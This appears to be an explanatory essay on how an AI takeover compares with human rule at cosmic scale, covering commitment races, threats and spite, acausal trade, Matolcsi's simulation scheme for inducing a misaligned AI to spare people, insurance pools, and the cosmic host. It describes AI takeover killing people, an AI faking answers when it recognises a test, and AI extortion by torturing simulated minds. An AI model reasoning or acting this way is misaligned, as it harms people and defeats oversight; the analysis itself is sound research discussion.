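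Two reasonable civilizations could still disagree about what makes a bargain fair. Kokotajlo mentions two standard rules. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose two civilizations are dividing 100 galaxies. One values them all equally, and the other has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 67 to the first and 33 to the second, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each has committed to fight for the rule that favors it, the first will demand 67 galaxies and the second 50, for a total of 117 when only 100 exist to divide.

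One objection to the worry about commitment races is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the problem. Kokotajlo replies that waiting to learn more would be better for everyone, but that each agent gains by committing before it knows enough. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can bind itself permanently by editing its code, which no human can do, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify far more work on them.

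### Threats and spite

A civilization may also demand resources by threatening something its neighbor values. In Clifton's example, the victim loses 5 by giving in, and the threatener gains 5. If the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the victim loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. This outcome is worse for both than if no threat had been made, but it can still happen if the threatener expects the victim to give in and the victim expects a bluff.

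The risk of alien threats counts against human rule, because the best way to threaten someone depends on what they care about. An alien could threaten to destroy a paperclip-maximizing AI's paperclips, which would be no loss to anyone else. If a ruler cared about conscious beings, the alien could threaten to create and torture billions of them. Kokotajlo observes that if an AI with good values ended up fighting other value systems everywhere, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer. A sadistic or wholly selfish ruler would be less exposed to this kind of threat, so the danger is greatest with the rulers whose empires would otherwise be best.

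Spite makes every kind of conflict more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake, and explains that a spiteful agent minds destruction less because the other side suffers too, and enjoys victory more because the other side has lost. In the earlier example of 100 disputed galaxies, if each side counts every galaxy the other holds as half a galaxy lost, a 60–40 division is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger side, and war is worth 50 − 15 = 35. Spite has halved the benefit of peace from 10 to 5. If each side minded the other's gains as much as it valued its own, peace would have no advantage over war.

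### Whether humans would be better neighbors

Some humans care about other minds for their own sake, including minds very unlike their own. Sparing weak civilizations takes so few resources that a ruler who cared about aliens only as much as most people care about endangered frogs might still protect every inhabited world in the empire. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would care even that much, although an AI trained on human writing might pick up some of this concern.

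Caring about aliens can also mean wanting to hurt them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Althaus points out that sadists enjoy inflicting suffering and that most fanatical ideologies demonize outsiders and call for excessive punishment. A fanatic may sincerely believe it is good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who can include everyone who doesn't share the ideology. Aliens are about as far outside a human in-group as anyone could be, so a fanatical ruler might keep them alive to convert or punish them, whereas an indifferent AI might kill them for their star's energy.

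If cruelty takes as few resources as protection, who gains power matters a great deal. Davidson argues that the people most likely to seize permanent power are more ruthless than average, and Althaus's worry applies to the kind of dogmatic group that Olson expects to launch the first probes. Still, a ruler who is ruthless towards rivals could be sentimental about harmless creatures. Human rule therefore seems more likely than AI takeover to lead to weak aliens being deliberately protected, but also more likely to lead to them being deliberately tormented.

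Whether the ruler treated aliens well or badly would usually have a small effect on the cosmic scale. Fifty billion solar systems are at most a billionth of the resources that the formula counts as one unit. Even if their inhabitants lived as well or as badly as the energy in those systems allowed, M would change by about a billionth. Cruelty could affect the ranking only if the ruler devoted a sizable part of the empire to it, for instance by creating ever more victims to punish.

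War with equals could affect far more. Suppose that the civilizations bordering Earth's winner hold five times as much as it does and create value of 0.6 per unit of resources, and that a war would destroy a tenth of what they have. The war would lower M by 0.3. If the human ruler's empire is worth 0.3 and the AI's 0.1, as in earlier examples, and both are certain to expand, the ruler leads by 0.2. Ignoring the winner's own losses, that lead disappears if the ruler is 67 percentage points more likely than the AI to start such a war. If war would destroy a third of the neighbors' resources, a difference of 20 points is enough. If the AI is more likely to start one, the ruler's lead grows.

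### Whether AI would bargain better

Davidson suggests that an AI might be less likely to start wars because it bargains better. Clifton does not expect humans to use rational bargaining strategies consistently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People typically refuse unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. A proud ruler might likewise reject a border settlement that seemed unfair, even if accepting it would leave them better off. But Clifton warns that AI systems could acquire similar habits if their training resembles evolution, and that they lack the ways humans evolved to show they mean what they say, such as visible anger.

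A human ruler can also take AI advice. *Project Ideas* suggests that AI negotiators could handle more parties and more complicated deals than humans can, while leaving final approval to people. They might also explore offers more freely, because the people they represent could dismiss an embarrassing proposal as a machine error. In Hanson and colleagues' model, our descendants would not meet another expanding civilization for at least 200 million years. By then, a ruler's government should have access to diplomatic skill as good as any AI's. The advice helps only if the ruler follows it, so it would be useless to a ruler whose ideology forbids compromise with aliens.

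An AI that is skilled at bargaining may still go to war. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, and that they might use them when negotiating rules for settling space. One simplified program in the paper demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. This is more flexible than a fixed demand, but it can still lead to war with anyone who insists on 51%.

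The most important decisions may come soon after the takeover, when the new AI or human ruler decides what it will never concede. An AI can more easily bind itself permanently, and may do so before it understands the consequences. A human ruler commits more slowly and less reliably, and so has more time to reconsider, unless the ruler orders an obedient AI to enforce those commitments forever.

### Making a misaligned AI a better neighbor

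Developers who fail to align an AI might still influence how it treats others. *Project Ideas* lists traits that could help, such as an absence of spite, diminishing returns to resources, and values that others can satisfy with few resources. It notes that some aliens may share many of our values, and ECL may give another reason to care about their welfare. Instilling these traits would raise the value of an AI takeover relative to human rule, since nobody can train a future dictator in the same way. It would also give a dictator better AI advisers.

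Removing spite looks like the simplest of these aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests not selecting AI systems for how well they do relative to others, and filtering out human feedback that rewards spite. An AI without spite might be easier to exploit, which would be bad if it partly shared human values. The researchers don't think this outweighs the benefit, because others could exploit the lack of spite only if they believed it was real. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it had studied whether training on zero-sum games produces general spitefulness but had not published the results. Its *Summer Update 2026* announced a narrower focus on malevolent personas in AI models.

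Preventing hasty commitments is harder, because an AI that never commits may lose to one that does. A more careful AI could commit to fighting only if the other side rejects a reasonable split. Clifton shows that both sides can prefer this to playing Chicken if the split gives each of them more than they would expect from that game. But this approach fails if the two sides calculate the split differently, as they would if each used a different one of the two fairness rules.

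*Safe Pareto improvements* avoid that difficulty. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines them as changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, so they don't have to agree on what is fair. One example is a *surrogate goal*. A civilization that fears threats against conscious beings could come to care just as much about preventing some harmless event, such as the creation of a particular meaningless pattern. If that event is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will target it instead, and nobody will suffer if bargaining breaks down and the threat is carried out. The civilization must still give in exactly as often as before, or the threatener will have no reason to switch. Surrogate goals would do more for a ruler with humane values than for a paperclip maximizer, whose losses matter to nobody else.

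An AI could rule out such arrangements by committing too soon. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test current models for this mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported its first tests in 2026 but said very limited staff were holding the work back.

One unusual proposal is to give an AI a goal that almost anyone could help it achieve. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, calls a value *porous* if it concerns a vast region but takes up almost none of the resources there. For example, the AI might want other superintelligences to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI couldn't make the cookies for them, but they could make them using almost no resources and ask for something in return.

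Bostrom combines this with the AI's main goal. Let U₁ measure success at the main goal, such as making paperclips, and let U₂ be the fraction of independently created alien AIs that have made a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and as long as U₁ is not negative, the AI maximizes

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. Bostrom considers an AI with 10¹¹ galaxies and a γ of 0.1, and says that it would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. If U₁ is proportional to the number of galaxies, the correct figure is ten times smaller. One percentage point multiplies U by only 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001, so the AI would give up at most a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Bostrom then supposes that aliens capture 1% of this, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. That would leave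 about 100 galaxies for human benefit, compared with the thousand that Bostrom calculates.

Bostrom designed porous values mainly for acausal trade, in which aliens would have to guess what a cookie is. The recipe must therefore be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilization at our level, because such a civilization could make cookies without being able to offer anything in return. Aliens at a border could ask for the recipe, then trade a file they could make effortlessly for territory or safe passage, even if they had no other goods the AI wanted. But U₂ has to be defined carefully. If it counted the fraction of all regions of space with a cookie, and almost every region were uninhabited, no bargain could change U₂ enough for the AI to care. If it counted every alien AI equally, aliens could gain influence by building more AIs, so Bostrom wants to count only those with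 independent origins.

All these proposals require developers to shape an AI that they have failed to align. *Project Ideas* argues that there is still hope, because a lack of spite might be common under some kinds of training even if obedience to correction is unnatural and hard to instil. But developers can't test how an AI will behave after it has escaped their control, and a trait added by a little extra training may not last until then. As a last resort, they could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that seemed likely to treat other civilizations best, though a model that recognized the test could fake its answers.

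## Trade without contact after a takeover

The winner on Earth could also trade acausally with civilizations it will never meet or hear from, with each side acting on its prediction of the other. Civilizations that kept control of their own AI might use such trade to save people from a misaligned AI on Earth, or to influence a human ruler. The same reasoning also makes extortion possible without any contact.

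### How the trade works

Suppose two civilizations, the Builders and the Gardeners, live so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. The Builders want as many towers as possible, the Gardeners want living planets to survive, and neither cares where in the universe this happens. The Builders have found a living planet and could replace it with one planet's worth of towers. The Gardeners would give up as many as 50 of their own lifeless planets to save it.

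Each civilization first works out that others like its partner probably exist, and builds a detailed model of how they reason. It then uses this model to predict what the partner would do under various conditions. The Gardeners predict that the Builders would spare a living planet if they got enough towers in return, and the Builders predict that the Gardeners would cover ten of their own planets with towers in exchange. Both act on these predictions, so the Builders leave the planet alone and the Gardeners build the towers. The Builders gain 10 − 1 = 9 planets' worth of towers, and the Gardeners gain the equivalent of 50 − 10 = 40 planets.

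The Gardeners do their part of the trade only if they predict that the Builders will spare the planet. They would never see the Builders cheat, but if they model the Builders accurately, they will predict any cheating.

The predictions don't have to be perfect. Let *d* be the probability that the Gardeners help the Builders if the Builders spare the planet, minus the probability that they help if the Builders destroy it. Sparing the planet gains the Builders 10*d* − 1 on average, so they should do it if *d* is above 10 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the Gardeners should help if doing so makes the Builders at least 20 percentage points more likely to spare the planet. If the Gardeners would help whatever happened, *d* is zero and the Builders have no reason to spare the planet. Builders who follow causal decision theory (CDT) also set *d* to zero, because nothing they do can affect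 the Gardeners.

Each side also needs something to offer, so each must care about what happens in places it will never reach. And they have to settle on terms without talking. Both benefit if the Gardeners give between 1 and 50 planets, but if the Builders insist on at least 30 and the Gardeners will give at most 20, there is no trade.

People today can't trade with a future superintelligence in this way because they would need to understand AI far better to predict what it would do. If they released an AI because it had promised to share the universe, they would be guessing that it would keep its word, and their guess would be the same whether or not it meant to. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise, so it would have no practical reason to use a substantial part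 of the universe for our benefit.

### What it costs an AI to spare people

The AI's most likely trading partners are civilizations, alien or human, that kept control of their own AI. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and in some of them humanity may have aligned its AI. People in those branches could make some paperclips in their own territory if a paperclip-maximizing AI in our branch spares its makers.

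The AI would need little incentive to spare people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, or perhaps about a trillionth if it preserved people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains). An AI that cared even slightly about people might therefore spare them without getting anything in return.

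A commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give up a small share of its resources for them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the budget on apples, and a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up that billionth, which he thought was a fairly natural trait for an AI to have. Compensation from outside matters most if he is wrong, since it can appeal to an AI that cares nothing for people. But it has to be worth more to the AI than everything it would lose.

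### Matolcsi's simulations

David Matolcsi proposed a concrete version of this trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity aligns its AI and settles much of the universe, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is barely able to take over a planet. If no computer simulation is good enough, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets and watch.

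When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes smart enough to work out whether its world is simulated. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

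An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is being tested. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and that by sparing Earth it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. It should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose also that half of all civilizations keep control of their AI and that each of these runs two simulations. Then 100 civilizations produce 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones. An AI with no other evidence should be two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation, and should expect to gain about six planets by sparing Earth.

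The scheme could work even if success is rare. If only one civilization in a million keeps control, it has to run about 100,000 simulations to raise the chance to 1/11. At ten planets each, they would use a million planets, which is very little for a civilization with 5 × 10¹⁹ stars.

Giving one planet for each of the million real takeovers would also take exactly a million planets. The simulations are therefore just another way to carry out an acausal trade, and Matolcsi accepts that their number makes no difference to an AI already willing to trade acausally. They are meant for other AIs, such as one that follows causal decision theory (CDT). That AI would ignore a distant trading partner, but it might still comply because, if it is in a simulation, its good behavior will cause the reward.

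One commenter pointed out that the AI could run simulations too. After conquering the universe, it could simulate its own early days many times and reward the copies that had ignored humanity. If humanity had only a small chance of winning, the AI could easily devote more resources to simulations than humanity could. The commenter concluded that the share humanity can bargain for is roughly proportional to its chance of winning. Greenblatt answered that even a very small share should be enough, because sparing people takes so few resources.

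Ten planets may be too small a reward. Matolcsi notes that by Ord's figures a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, and estimates that an AI with alien neighbors could lose around one part in a hundred million of its resources from such a delay. Simulators would have to offer more to an AI that cared about this loss. They also can't prevent killing during the takeover. An AI racing rivals would give up a few planets of its reward if killing many people quickly improved its chance of gaining control of the universe. Greenblatt's estimates account for such rewards, and he still expects a misaligned takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

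### Whether the survivors would pay

Nate Soares had already argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) against the hope that agents who reason acausally are friendly to one another and might leave humanity a few stars. First, he doubts that the survivors would want to give up part of their universe in a trade. One large universe might be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in one room than in separate rooms. In that case, people who controlled a whole universe would rather keep all of it.

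Matolcsi answered that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save Earth in another branch, and that only a few of them need to do so. If the people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own one hundred-millionth of it. Matolcsi intends to be one of the people who give up planets.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that anyone can make such a promise today, because the future Matolcsi will be safe and may have other values. Dai compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult ignores. Matolcsi thought a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise that cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that this fraction seems small to us because each extra dollar is worth less to us than the last, whereas future utilitarians may value the last planet as much as the first.

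The branches where humanity survives may also have too little total weight to offer much in trade. Soares explained that our estimate of a 20% chance of success may reflect uncertainty about whether the problem is easy or far beyond us, so it doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. If the problem is far beyond us, humanity fails in nearly all of them. Suppose success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The surviving branches would then have about 1/2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or one part in 4 × 10²². Since the reachable universe has at most about 10²³ stars, survivors who gave up everything could secure only a star or two for humanity in the other branches.

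Matolcsi doubted that so many coincidences separate success from failure, given how much chance events can change in a few years. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's work makes a takeover less likely by just one in ten billion. A single quantum event decades ago could have prevented Soares's birth, so changing one event can change the outcome in about one in ten billion branches, which is far more than one in 2⁷⁵. If Soares's work makes less difference than one in ten billion, it is hard to see why it would be worth doing. Soares agreed that chance has great influence over decades, since it determines who is born, but still guessed that a doomed Earth today would need more than 75 lucky events.

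Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy and that trade would be difficult even if one branch in ten billion survived. If sparing people takes a billionth of each AI's resources, the surviving branch would have to give up ten times everything it owned to compensate them all.

### Whom they would pay for

If humanity rarely survives in nearby branches, help has to come from civilizations that know less about us. Soares argued that they would struggle to single us out, because most of the countless plausible civilizations they can imagine never existed, and they have to guess which ones really fell to an AI. Soares compared this to a gas that once filled one corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules now, but very hard to pick one that really came from the corner.

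Each bit of information a civilization lacks doubles the number of candidates and so halves what it can offer each one. A civilization that offers a billionth of 5 × 10¹⁹ stars has 50 billion stars to divide. If it lacks 36 bits, there are 69 billion candidates, and each gets less than one star. If it lacks 50 bits, each gets about 0.00004 of a star. Soares thought that even a superintelligence might lack as many as 1,000 bits.

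Matolcsi replied that the simulators don't need to know which AI killed which civilization, as long as they simulate each kind of AI about as often as it really arises. Suppose only two AIs exist, one real and one simulated, and neither knows which it is. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews. Each is offered a deal in which it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Accepting gains each AI 4.5 planets on average, so the real AI spares its makers even though the simulated AI has different goals.

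Matolcsi proposed a bet on this point, but while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the argument from missing information was wrong. Those offering the trade could wait for a real species in their own territory to build a misaligned AI, and use that AI instead of inventing one. Even if they invented one, AIs that couldn't tell the difference should accept the trade, because together they would end up with more.

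But Soares concludes from this that it is more accurate to say an AI might sell us to aliens. Payers who find a real species about to lose control could buy it from its AI for one star and add another as a bonus, without having to hide and pretend that the species' world is a simulation. Some aliens would treat us well in the hope that others would do the same for them. Others would have reasons of their own, so the result might be strange rather than pleasant. Soares now accepts that the share of aliens who would honor such a bargain is not vanishingly small.

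Soares also expects other bidders. An AI that has taken over in another branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI on Earth turns its last planet into staples. The human buyers would have to beat every such offer.

Matolcsi also conceded that the plan might not work and that, despite the post's title, it tricks nobody, because people in successful worlds supply all the resources for saving people in failed ones. Matolcsi accepted, too, that someone who wants to maximize total well-being should reject the plan, because it gives up several planets to save one.

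### An insurance pool

Greenblatt thinks alien civilizations could insure one another. Before they build advanced AI, none of them knows whether it will keep control of it. Each would be better off if those that succeed use some of their resources to save those that fail. They don't need to agree on this in advance, as long as the successful ones later act as they would have wanted to beforehand.

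If one civilization in a thousand succeeds, it has to cover 999 failures. Giving a billionth of its resources for each would take about a millionth in total, but the AIs might demand far more. Soares considered a pool in which one member in a thousand succeeds, successful members contribute a millionth of their resources, and competition and other losses reduce the value of the contributions by another factor of a thousand. Each failed civilization then gets 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² of the resources its AI controls. By Greenblatt's estimates, this might be enough to preserve people as uploads but might not compensate the AI for the delay from leaving them physically alive.

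Soares doubts that competent civilizations would join an insurance pool with us. Soares argues that we may be like lifelong smokers who already have a large tumor, whom insurers don't want as customers. If alignment is too hard for civilizations like ours, nearly all the members would fail together. Greenblatt replied that people could buy this insurance at the age of ten, before they started smoking. Greenblatt's point is that we don't yet know that we will fail, so similar civilizations should see us as a reasonable risk. Greenblatt also expects that more than one in a thousand of them would succeed, even in unusually bad cases.

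The argument depends mainly on how closely the failures are correlated, and much less on whether an average civilization has a 20% or an 80% chance of success.

### How much of the future this recovers

Even if the trade works, people keep only one solar system out of about 5 × 10¹⁹, which adds at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the AI's score in the bookkeeping formula. Those who give the AI something in exchange for sparing humanity lose more than that. The trade therefore leaves the comparison with human rule practically unchanged for anyone who judges takeovers by their total effect on the universe, but it removes much of the reason to prefer human rule for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

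A commenter on Matolcsi's post described such trades as multiplying whatever success humanity achieves elsewhere. The trades can move some of that success to a world where humanity failed, but can't substitute for it. A civilization that wants half of an AI's universe has to offer at least as much in return.

The first of two ways to recover more value depends on the AI having limited wants. If an AI only wants to survive or to finish some large but finite task, it loses little by handing power to a human-aligned successor that will protect it. Matolcsi would guarantee survival or success to any simulated AI that did this. One that merely spared people would get a 50% chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would get at most 25%. If the offer worked, the value of the takeover could rise from almost nothing to nearly that of a well-run human future. But the AI might prefer to conquer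 the universe and grant endless life to simulated copies of itself, and Matolcsi doesn't know which it would choose.

The other possible trade is with an AI that would do active harm. If it planned to fill space with suffering, distant civilizations might offer it a large territory in return for leaving out the worst parts. Suppose an AI with *u* = −0.2 agreed to a harmless substitute that raised its *u* to 0, and the civilizations gave up resources they would have used to create 0.05 of value. The net gain for the universe would be 0.15. Such a trade could matter far more to the comparison than whether Earth survives.

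### Human rulers as buyers and sellers

Published proposals for these trades concern AI systems, but a human ruler could be either party. A ruler could trade resources to save people in branches where AI took over. Bostrom suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that human wants are easy to satisfy with limited resources, since most of us would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. A ruler with a billion galaxies would lose little by trading one away.

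But all the payments would depend on one person. Suppose 1% of people would be willing to pay. If everyone owned an equal share of the universe, 80 million people would pay, a million times as many as Matolcsi needs. If one person owned everything and were no more generous than average, there would be a 99% chance that nobody paid. People who seize absolute power are probably less generous than average.

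A ruler might selfishly want to trade to rescue their other selves, whom AI may have killed in the branches where it won. But rescuing one person and a few relatives would take fewer resources than rescuing a whole population. And like Matolcsi's future self, a ruler who has already won has nothing left to fear, and nobody could enforce a promise made before the takeover. If autocrats control many of the worlds that avoid AI takeover, an AI should expect fewer offers for the people it holds.

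Distant civilizations might also do something a ruler values in exchange for better treatment of the ruler's subjects. A ruler who craves glory might value monuments in a galaxy they will never see, and one who wants a religion to spread as widely as possible might value temples there. But most of what autocrats have traditionally wanted, such as wealth or comfort, would have to reach the ruler in person, so distant civilizations couldn't provide it.

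Simulations avoid this problem because the simulators can reward a ruler directly. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argues that simulated tests would give strong agents a reason to protect weak ones. The simulators would remove every sign of the outside world, even from mathematics and logic. The argument applies to a dictator as well as to an AI, since either might be facing such a test. However, many past rulers who believed that a god was judging them were cruel anyway or thought that the god approved.

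How much distant civilizations would have to offer also depends on why the ruler mistreats people. With loyal AI forces, a ruler who oppresses subjects only to prevent rebellion could safely give them more freedom, so even a small offer might be enough. A ruler who enjoys domination would have to value the offer more than the enjoyment. As with AI, treating the population of one planet better has almost no effect on the cosmic total. Better treatment could have a large effect if the ruler would otherwise fill thousands of galaxies with oppressed subjects, but distant civilizations would then have to offer much more.

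### Extortion without contact

An agent can use the same kind of prediction to make threats. Suppose a distant AI adopts a policy of torturing simulated people unless civilizations that care about them build what it wants. The civilizations learn of the threat only by predicting this policy, and the AI predicts which of them will give in.

If the AI gains 4 when a target gives in and loses 1 when it has to carry out the threat, making threats benefits the AI on average as long as more than 20% of targets give in. If nobody would ever give in, the AI has no reason to threaten anyone. With accurate predictions, it can threaten only those who would give in. This is why many who study acausal trade think it best never to yield. But an AI could also commit itself to punish everyone who refuses, hoping that others will see this and give in, which leads back to the commitment races that Kokotajlo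 describes.

An offer can be hard to tell from a threat. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it was created, and would give even the uncooperative ones a server, partly so that nobody can call the plan a threat. But Soares thinks some AIs would still see it as one. If an AI cares about the average quality of its experiences across all its copies, then creating many copies whose fate depends on whether they obey makes it worse off unless it obeys. Soares expects such an AI to ignore the offer.

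After an AI takeover, extortion could make survivors worse off than if the AI had killed them. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to harm people for its own sake, but mentions that it might do so as part of a threat, or because another system rewarded it for carrying out a threat. The insurance pool adds to this danger because, if distant civilizations will reward an AI for saving people, an AI that would otherwise ignore its captives has a reason to threaten them or create more. The civilizations could refuse to give anything for people whom an AI had endangered to get the reward, but they would have to infer its motives from a great distance.

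A human ruler could also threaten to torture subjects to extract concessions from trading partners, and might be more convincing than an AI. An indifferent AI would have to spend resources on torture it doesn't want, while a sadistic ruler would enjoy it, so the trading partners would have to take the ruler's threat seriously. They might still decide that giving in only encourages such rulers.

Human rulers could also be victims, since they can fear for a child, a religion or an afterlife. A frightened ruler might obey an imagined simulator that an AI would dismiss. Advice from AI might not help. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an oracle, an AI built only to predict what its users will observe. The oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and that the simulators will decide what it observes next. To be accurate,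 it would then have to predict whatever the simulators chose to make true, and they could choose answers that served their own interests.

Simulators might, for example, get the ruler to sign an unfair treaty with aliens. All possible simulators would also benefit if the ruler handed power to an AI that worked out what they were likely to want and provided it. A ruler who completely trusted an oracle under simulators' influence could turn human rule into an AI takeover without noticing.

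Extortion can affect far more than one planet, because threats may involve vast numbers of simulated minds and a winner who gives in may hand over whole galaxies. It lowers the value of a victory by whichever side is more likely to give in or make threats. As with threats between neighbors, a humane ruler is the most tempting target, and a cruel one may be the most dangerous extortionist.

### Norms among superintelligences

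The trades described so far each involve a few parties and specific terms. If many advanced civilizations predict one another's choices, they may also settle on general rules. Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate reality on the largest scale. They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because we may be in a simulation and because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

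The host may have no physical access to our part of the universe, but it could influence it as any other acausal trader could, by doing things in its own territory that distant agents care about and making those actions depend on how it predicts the agents will behave. Its members might agree on rules because advanced societies tend to develop similar values, or because they all gain by coordinating. Even members at war with each other might want a strong arbitrator to stop the fighting.

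Bostrom argues that a new superintelligence would have selfish and moral reasons to follow these rules. Breaking them could leave it worse off, and it may owe established civilizations respect, much as a traveler in a sleeping compartment should respect the others' wish to have the window open. A "good cosmic citizen" might still be free to use part of its territory as it liked.

Such norms could affect the comparison far more than trades that save a single planet. Suppose they led an AI whose *u* would otherwise be 0 to devote a tenth of its resources to purposes worth 0.6 per unit. Its *u* would rise to 0.06, an increase about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as large as sparing our solar system could add. The same norms might improve human rule by stopping a ruler from creating victims, or worsen it by requiring the ruler to give up part of an empire they would have used well.

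Bostrom suspects that the host cares more about whether a newcomer cooperates than about exactly what it wants. A newcomer content with limited resources would be easier to live with, which counts in favor of AI aligned with ordinary human wants. If misaligned AIs usually have insatiable and conflicting goals, the host may prefer that we solve alignment. But if misalignment leads to the same goal everywhere, and the host is mostly AIs that share it, the host may welcome another.

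The argument applies less clearly to dictators. A ruler who wants only a few galaxies might suit the host well, but one who wants to impose a single ideology on the universe would not. Bostrom also worries that automated censorship and lie detectors could let a regime prevent social change forever. The host may want us to build superintelligence because a superintelligence could understand and follow its norms far better than we can. If so, a dictator who stopped AI development to protect the regime would disappoint the host, which might prefer a cooperative but misaligned AI.

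All of this depends on what the host is like, and nobody has observed one. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether minds with separate origins come to think alike. If such minds don't come to think alike, the host may have no common norms to follow. Even if it has them, pleasing the host is good from a cosmopolitan perspective only if its members value something worth having. For example, a host made up mostly of paperclip maximizers might follow its shared norms and still leave the universe nearly worthless.

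## Evidential cooperation and the value of each outcome

How AI takeover compares with human rule depends on whose values we use to judge the results. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an argument for giving some weight to the values of other agents, including aliens and perhaps AIs that we can never contact. If the argument works, we should assign a little value to a takeover that fills galaxies with things we find pointless, provided agents elsewhere want those things. That value depends on how people make decisions today, whether or not the winner practises ECL.

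### Cooperation through similarity

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "cooperate" or "defect" without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person cares only about their own money. In the letter, the organizer says they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

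Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by defecting. But each person gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), if your cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *d*, it adds $38*d* to your expected income and costs you $5. Cooperating is therefore better if *d* is above about 13 percentage points.

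A large enough universe contains many agents who make decisions as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and live where little suffering remains. You could reduce it by one more unit, or produce 100 units of what distant agents want, such as art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two of you think alike, your decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too, and if you both help, you both gain.

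Oesterheld also works through an idealized case in which *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce B units for its own values or B′ units for each of *k* others chosen at random. If they all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one of them, so it can expect *k*B′ units in total. Helping others is better whenever *k*B′ is greater than B. In this case, each agent should care about the others' values as much as its own.

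Real correlations would mostly be far weaker, but there may be very many of them. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more to do so. As long as the agents otherwise decide independently, it is nearly certain that many more will cooperate, so, as Oesterheld points out, this isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward.

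Unlike acausal trade, ECL doesn't require a detailed model of any particular partner. An agent only has to believe that many others reason as it does. The agent may even help a civilization that could never return the help, because doing so is evidence that a third civilization will help the agent in the same way. Pretending to cooperate is pointless, because an agent that looks for ways to cheat has evidence that similar agents are cheating too.

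Learning too much about what others will do can make ECL impossible, because your choice is evidence about theirs only while you are unsure what they will choose. Finnveden notes that followers of EDT can therefore lose influence by learning things too early.

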